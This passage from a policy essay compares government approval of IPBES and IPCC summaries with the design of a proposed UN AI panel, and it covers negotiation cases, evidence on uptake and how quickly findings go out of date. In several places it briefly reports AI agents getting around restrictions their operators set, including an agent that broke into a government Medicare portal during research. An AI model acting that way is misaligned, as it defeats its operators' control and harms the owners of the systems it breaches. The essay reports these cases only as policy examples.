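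Other objections had more merit. The label "food first" described a scenario in which countries give priority to food production, farm unsustainably and damage nature. Some developing countries felt this did not reflect their situation, and a government with many hungry citizens could reasonably dislike a label that implies feeding them is the mistake. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 12 December 2024* (2024) records a similar complaint about wording that singled out certain groups of developing countries. By the end, some participants thought the text was "overly caveated", although according to the Bulletin the experts had protected the text's scientific integrity.

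The second summary, on transformative change, went more smoothly until the last day, when Brazil's delegate used his right to reopen text negotiated without him. He had reserved that right at the opening because he was his country's only delegate and could not sit in two working groups at once. The delegates from Luxembourg and Egypt, who were also alone, objected. Egypt proposed recording Brazil's comments in the report of the meeting and leaving the summary unchanged. The chair instead sent Brazil, the authors and other interested governments into a closed meeting, where they agreed on four changes.

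The passage on subsidies shows that such a negotiation can have mixed results. The draft referred to "repurposing" money that now goes to activities harmful to nature. Brazil wanted it to refer instead to a shift towards more sustainable business models, which would have been much vaguer. In the approved text, "eliminating, phasing out, or reforming" the harmful incentives can significantly reduce pressure on nature, and "could allow" governments to redirect the money to conservation. This wording is arguably firmer than the draft's on ending the subsidies, but weaker on where the money should go.

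Brazil also wanted the summary to say that only two or three published articles supported reducing production and consumption. The delegate said the passage might seem to endorse trade measures, which was a "red line" for him. The authors could check his claim about the evidence against their chapter, but his objection also involved a national interest, which they could not check that way. The four agreed changes do not include his sentence about the number of articles, but some participants still thought the text on reducing production had become weaker.

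These were the first substantive changes that any government had made to an IPBES summary in the final plenary. The European Union spoke of "a loss of trust". A co-chair of the Nexus talks warned that experts might become harder to recruit, which would seriously threaten a body that depends on volunteers.

### Sessions that went better

Government approval does not always weaken a summary. The values assessment went through six working-group sessions in July 2022 and ended with a standing ovation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 July 2022* (2022). Governments kept its call to move away from values that overemphasise short-term, individual material gain, which many of them must have found uncomfortable. Morocco had concerns but did not block the text. It said it could only "take note" of the report and asked for its reservation to be included in the meeting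 record.

In February 2026, governments approved the summary of the business assessment in Manchester. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), some countries wanted the summary to show how much harmful public subsidy and private investment goes to particular sectors, while others strongly opposed printing the figures. Governments also pushed for additions, including one that made the summary less bland. At their repeated request, it mentions alternative economic models, including "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should deliberately use fewer resources.

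The talks were still slow. On the working group's last scheduled day, delegates took until late afternoon to finish reading the detailed messages, then discussed tables and figures into the night (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 7 February 2026*, 2026).

### Who objects at the IPCC

A few sessions cannot show whether governments follow a pattern. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, looked for one in the Bulletin's records of how governments approved six IPCC summaries between 2013 and 2023. For 574 scientific statements, he noted which countries asked for a change and which defended the draft. He then used a statistical model to place countries that usually took the same side close together on a scale.

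Hai found large polluters at both ends of the range of government positions, with long-industrialised countries such as the United States at one end and emerging economies such as India at the other. A country's general political alignment, as measured by its votes in the UN General Assembly, explained 48% of the variation in its position, while its greenhouse gas emissions explained only 13%. The governments seem to have argued less about how bad climate change is than about who gets blamed in the text and who should pay. Small countries were mostly in the middle, probably because they had too few staff to speak often.

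Hai also tested whether firmer science reduces conflict, but found that politically opposed countries clashed slightly less over uncertain statements. His explanation is that large polluters who cannot agree on how to share the burden can still agree to stress the doubt, and they have less room to do so when the science is settled. The effect is small and the estimate imprecise. For a pair of countries as far apart politically as any in the data, there were about two fewer clashes over very uncertain statements than over very certain ones. For comparison, the United States and Saudi Arabia took opposite sides on 22 of the 574 statements and the same side on 14.

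The study measures who objects but not how much the objections change the text. Hai does give one example in which they clearly mattered. The draft of an IPCC summary on limiting climate change referred to phasing out fossil fuels. China suggested narrower wording about coal and inefficient subsidies, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the phrase. The approved summary does not call for a phase-out. In December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which presided over that year's UN climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out to keep warming below 1.5 °C. It could say so partly because governments had removed the statement from the IPCC summary, and it treated the statement's absence as a scientific finding.

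### Do governments own what they approve?

Defenders of approval say that a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence her own delegate agreed to. Some evidence supports this. The 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact, an agreement among nearly all the world's governments, paraphrases several statements from an approved IPCC summary. The national pollinator strategies that followed the first IPBES assessment also fit the claim.

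Governments have often approved IPBES summaries without doing much about them. After the 2022 session, IISD wrote that uptake "remains to be seen", partly because the concepts were hard to put into clear messages for decision-makers. In Manchester, the Latin American and Caribbean governments called uptake one of the Platform's "greatest challenges" and asked for shorter summaries in simpler language. Long negotiations probably make summaries harder to shorten and simplify, because each caveat that satisfies a delegation adds words. The Plenary also noted with concern how few members pay into the IPBES trust fund, which may be a sign that many governments don't feel they own the findings.

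IPBES plans to measure uptake more systematically. One of the indicators it adopted in 2026 counts new or revised policies and official decisions that explicitly cite or apply its findings, with progress reports due at the next Plenary in 2027. This count will not show whether government approval increased uptake, which would require comparing approved reports with similar ones that governments had not approved. One possible comparison is the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, whose text governments did not negotiate. It still made "ecosystem services" a common term in policy and led to the creation of IPBES. But governments gave IPBES, its successor, a Plenary, which suggests they thought the earlier arrangement lacked something.

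The clearest test of ownership came on 7 January 2026, when President Trump ordered the United States to leave IPBES, of which it was a founding member. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), also lists the IPCC. American delegates had spent years negotiating summaries in both bodies, but this did not keep their country in either. IPBES also lost money, and its chair said in Manchester that it needed to raise another $2.5 million a year to close its funding gap.

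The decision is weaker evidence about IPBES in particular, because the order covers 66 organisations, including the International Cotton Advisory Committee. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives general reasons such as sovereignty and economic prosperity. Neither document contains an objection by the administration to a finding about nature. Six other countries joined IPBES at about the same time, and by the end of the Manchester session every member state of the European Union belonged to it. Approval cannot bind a government that has decided to leave, though it may help to keep those that already want to cooperate.

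### What independence may cost an AI panel

The argument that independence will reduce the AI bodies' influence is stronger than the mixed record of IPBES might suggest. Officials who spend a week on a summary learn what is in it, and some of them later write policy in their own countries. Diplomats can also copy approved wording into an agreement without reopening the argument. If the UN Panel reports that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, a government can reply that it never agreed to that finding, and its diplomats will have to debate the point from the beginning.

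However, a veto would do more harm to an AI panel than to IPBES. A few countries are home to most of the leading AI companies, and under consensus any one of these countries could remove a finding about its own industry. Hai's result also suggests that the United States and China, although they compete over AI, could agree to stress the doubt where evidence is thin, because both may prefer not to have their companies restricted. The evidence is thinnest on catastrophic risk. Hai's result is only an analogy here, and the effect was small, but it gives no reason to expect the two countries' rivalry to protect the text.

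Caveats would probably do more damage than outright deletions. Suppose the authors bring this finding to an approval session:

*AI agents sometimes get around restrictions that their operators have set (well established).*

After an hour of negotiation, it might read:

*Some AI agents have, in certain tests and depending on their instructions, got around some of the restrictions that their operators had set (well established).*

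The authors could not reject the second version as false, because every word of it is true. They could have rejected the wording "only in tests", since the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research. But a minister who read the approved sentence would probably assume the problem was confined to laboratories.

An AI panel is better off without line-by-line government approval of its findings. It should then expect to work harder for governments' attention, for instance by briefing officials in person and answering their written comments.

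### How quickly findings go out of date

Even if approval did no harm to the text, it would be too slow. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier by September 2026. A three-year assessment begun at the launch would have been less than halfway to its Plenary by then. A statement in its first draft that AI systems fail at nearly all such problems would have been well established at the time, but badly wrong before governments saw the final version.

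Few findings about nature change within fourteen months. Wild bees, for example, are unlikely to stop being abundant near field margins in that time, so IPBES loses little by working slowly.

| Product | Time | Do governments approve the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IPBES assessment | Three years in the guide; the values assessment took four | Yes, the summary |
| Fast-track IPBES assessment | A little over two years for the business assessment | Yes, the summary |
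| International AI Safety Report | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates between them | No |
| UN Panel's annual report | About three months' work for the preliminary one | No |
| UN Panel's thematic brief | Less than three months after the OpenAI incident ended | No |

The fast-track procedure saves time with a simpler scoping stage and one main round of outside review instead of two. Some participants in Manchester complained that it strained the experts and left governments less time to comment. The time saved can also be lost at the end, because a finished report has to wait for the Plenary to meet. IPBES expects a fast-track assessment on monitoring biodiversity to be finished in 2026. The Plenary had planned to meet in the second half of that year but has postponed the session to the second half of 2027.

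An AI panel could not avoid this delay by writing faster. In a standard IPBES assessment, the first outside review takes at least six weeks and the second eight, and the final drafts are due twelve weeks before the Plenary. For those 26 weeks, the authors mostly wait for other people or answer them. The UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September 2026. Had it followed these steps, it could not have published before the end of January 2027, even if it had written the whole brief on 1 August 2026.

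The AI bodies' different formats suit different kinds of finding. A yearly report can cover every risk in one place, so readers can compare them, but parts of it will be old when it appears. To address this, the Safety Report's team published two Key Updates in late 2025, one in October on AI capabilities and one in November on safeguards. Such updates can correct the parts that age fastest, but readers then have to work out which older statements they replace.

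Briefs are quicker still, and they reach governments while an incident is on their minds. But incidents also determine what briefs cover, so a break-in at a government website will prompt one, while a slow decline in how well people can monitor AI systems may not, even if it matters more. A brief can also go out of date within days, as the Panel's did when Australia announced the Medicare breach.

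### Slow rules and quick findings

Most of the time that IPBES spends with governments goes into two things, the questions at the beginning and the summary at the end. An AI panel could keep the first and drop the second. The questions, the definitions and the rules for rating confidence do not need to change every time a company releases a model, so governments can afford to negotiate them. The division of work might look like this:

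| Part of the work | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and definitions | Governments, on a draft by the panel | Every three years |
| Methods, confidence terms, and rules on conflicts of interest and dissent | Governments, on a draft by the panel | Every three years |
| Annual report | The panel, after four weeks of comments from governments and outside experts | Yearly |
| Updates and briefs | The panel, after a check by a few outside experts | Within weeks of a major result or incident |

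Agreeing to the rules would commit governments less than approving every sentence would, but it would still have some force. If a government had agreed to a definition of "well established" and later rejected a finding with that label, it would have to explain which part of the definition the finding fails to meet, and so argue about evidence, where the panel is strongest.

Governments that lost their veto over findings might try to control the panel's questions instead. A country that did not want loss of control over AI assessed could try to keep it out of the scope. The panel should be able to add a question by a vote of, say, two thirds of its members, and should publish its reasons. If governments could not agree on new rules, the old ones would stay in force, so nobody could stop the panel's work by stalling.

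Governments also need a way to object to a finding, and Egypt's proposal in Windhoek would work well. A government that disputes a sentence could submit a short signed objection, which the panel would publish in the same way as a member's minority statement. The sentence would change only if the authors agreed with the objection. Morocco did something similar in 2022, when it recorded its reservation and let the others go ahead. Small delegations would also benefit, because officials could object in writing when they can't attend two sessions held at the same time.

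Quick publication will produce more mistakes than a three-year process, so besides dating its findings, the panel should keep one public list of those it has corrected, replaced or withdrawn. The list would also reduce the confusion that separate updates cause, because a minister's adviser could quickly check whether the panel still stands by a sentence from last year's report.

The General Assembly could approve the UN Panel's rules during its 2027 review, although the negotiators who limited governments' role in 2025 might resist. Their concern would be reasonable, because a body that approves the rules may later ask to approve the findings too. A resolution letting governments approve the rules would have to explicitly bar them from approving the findings.
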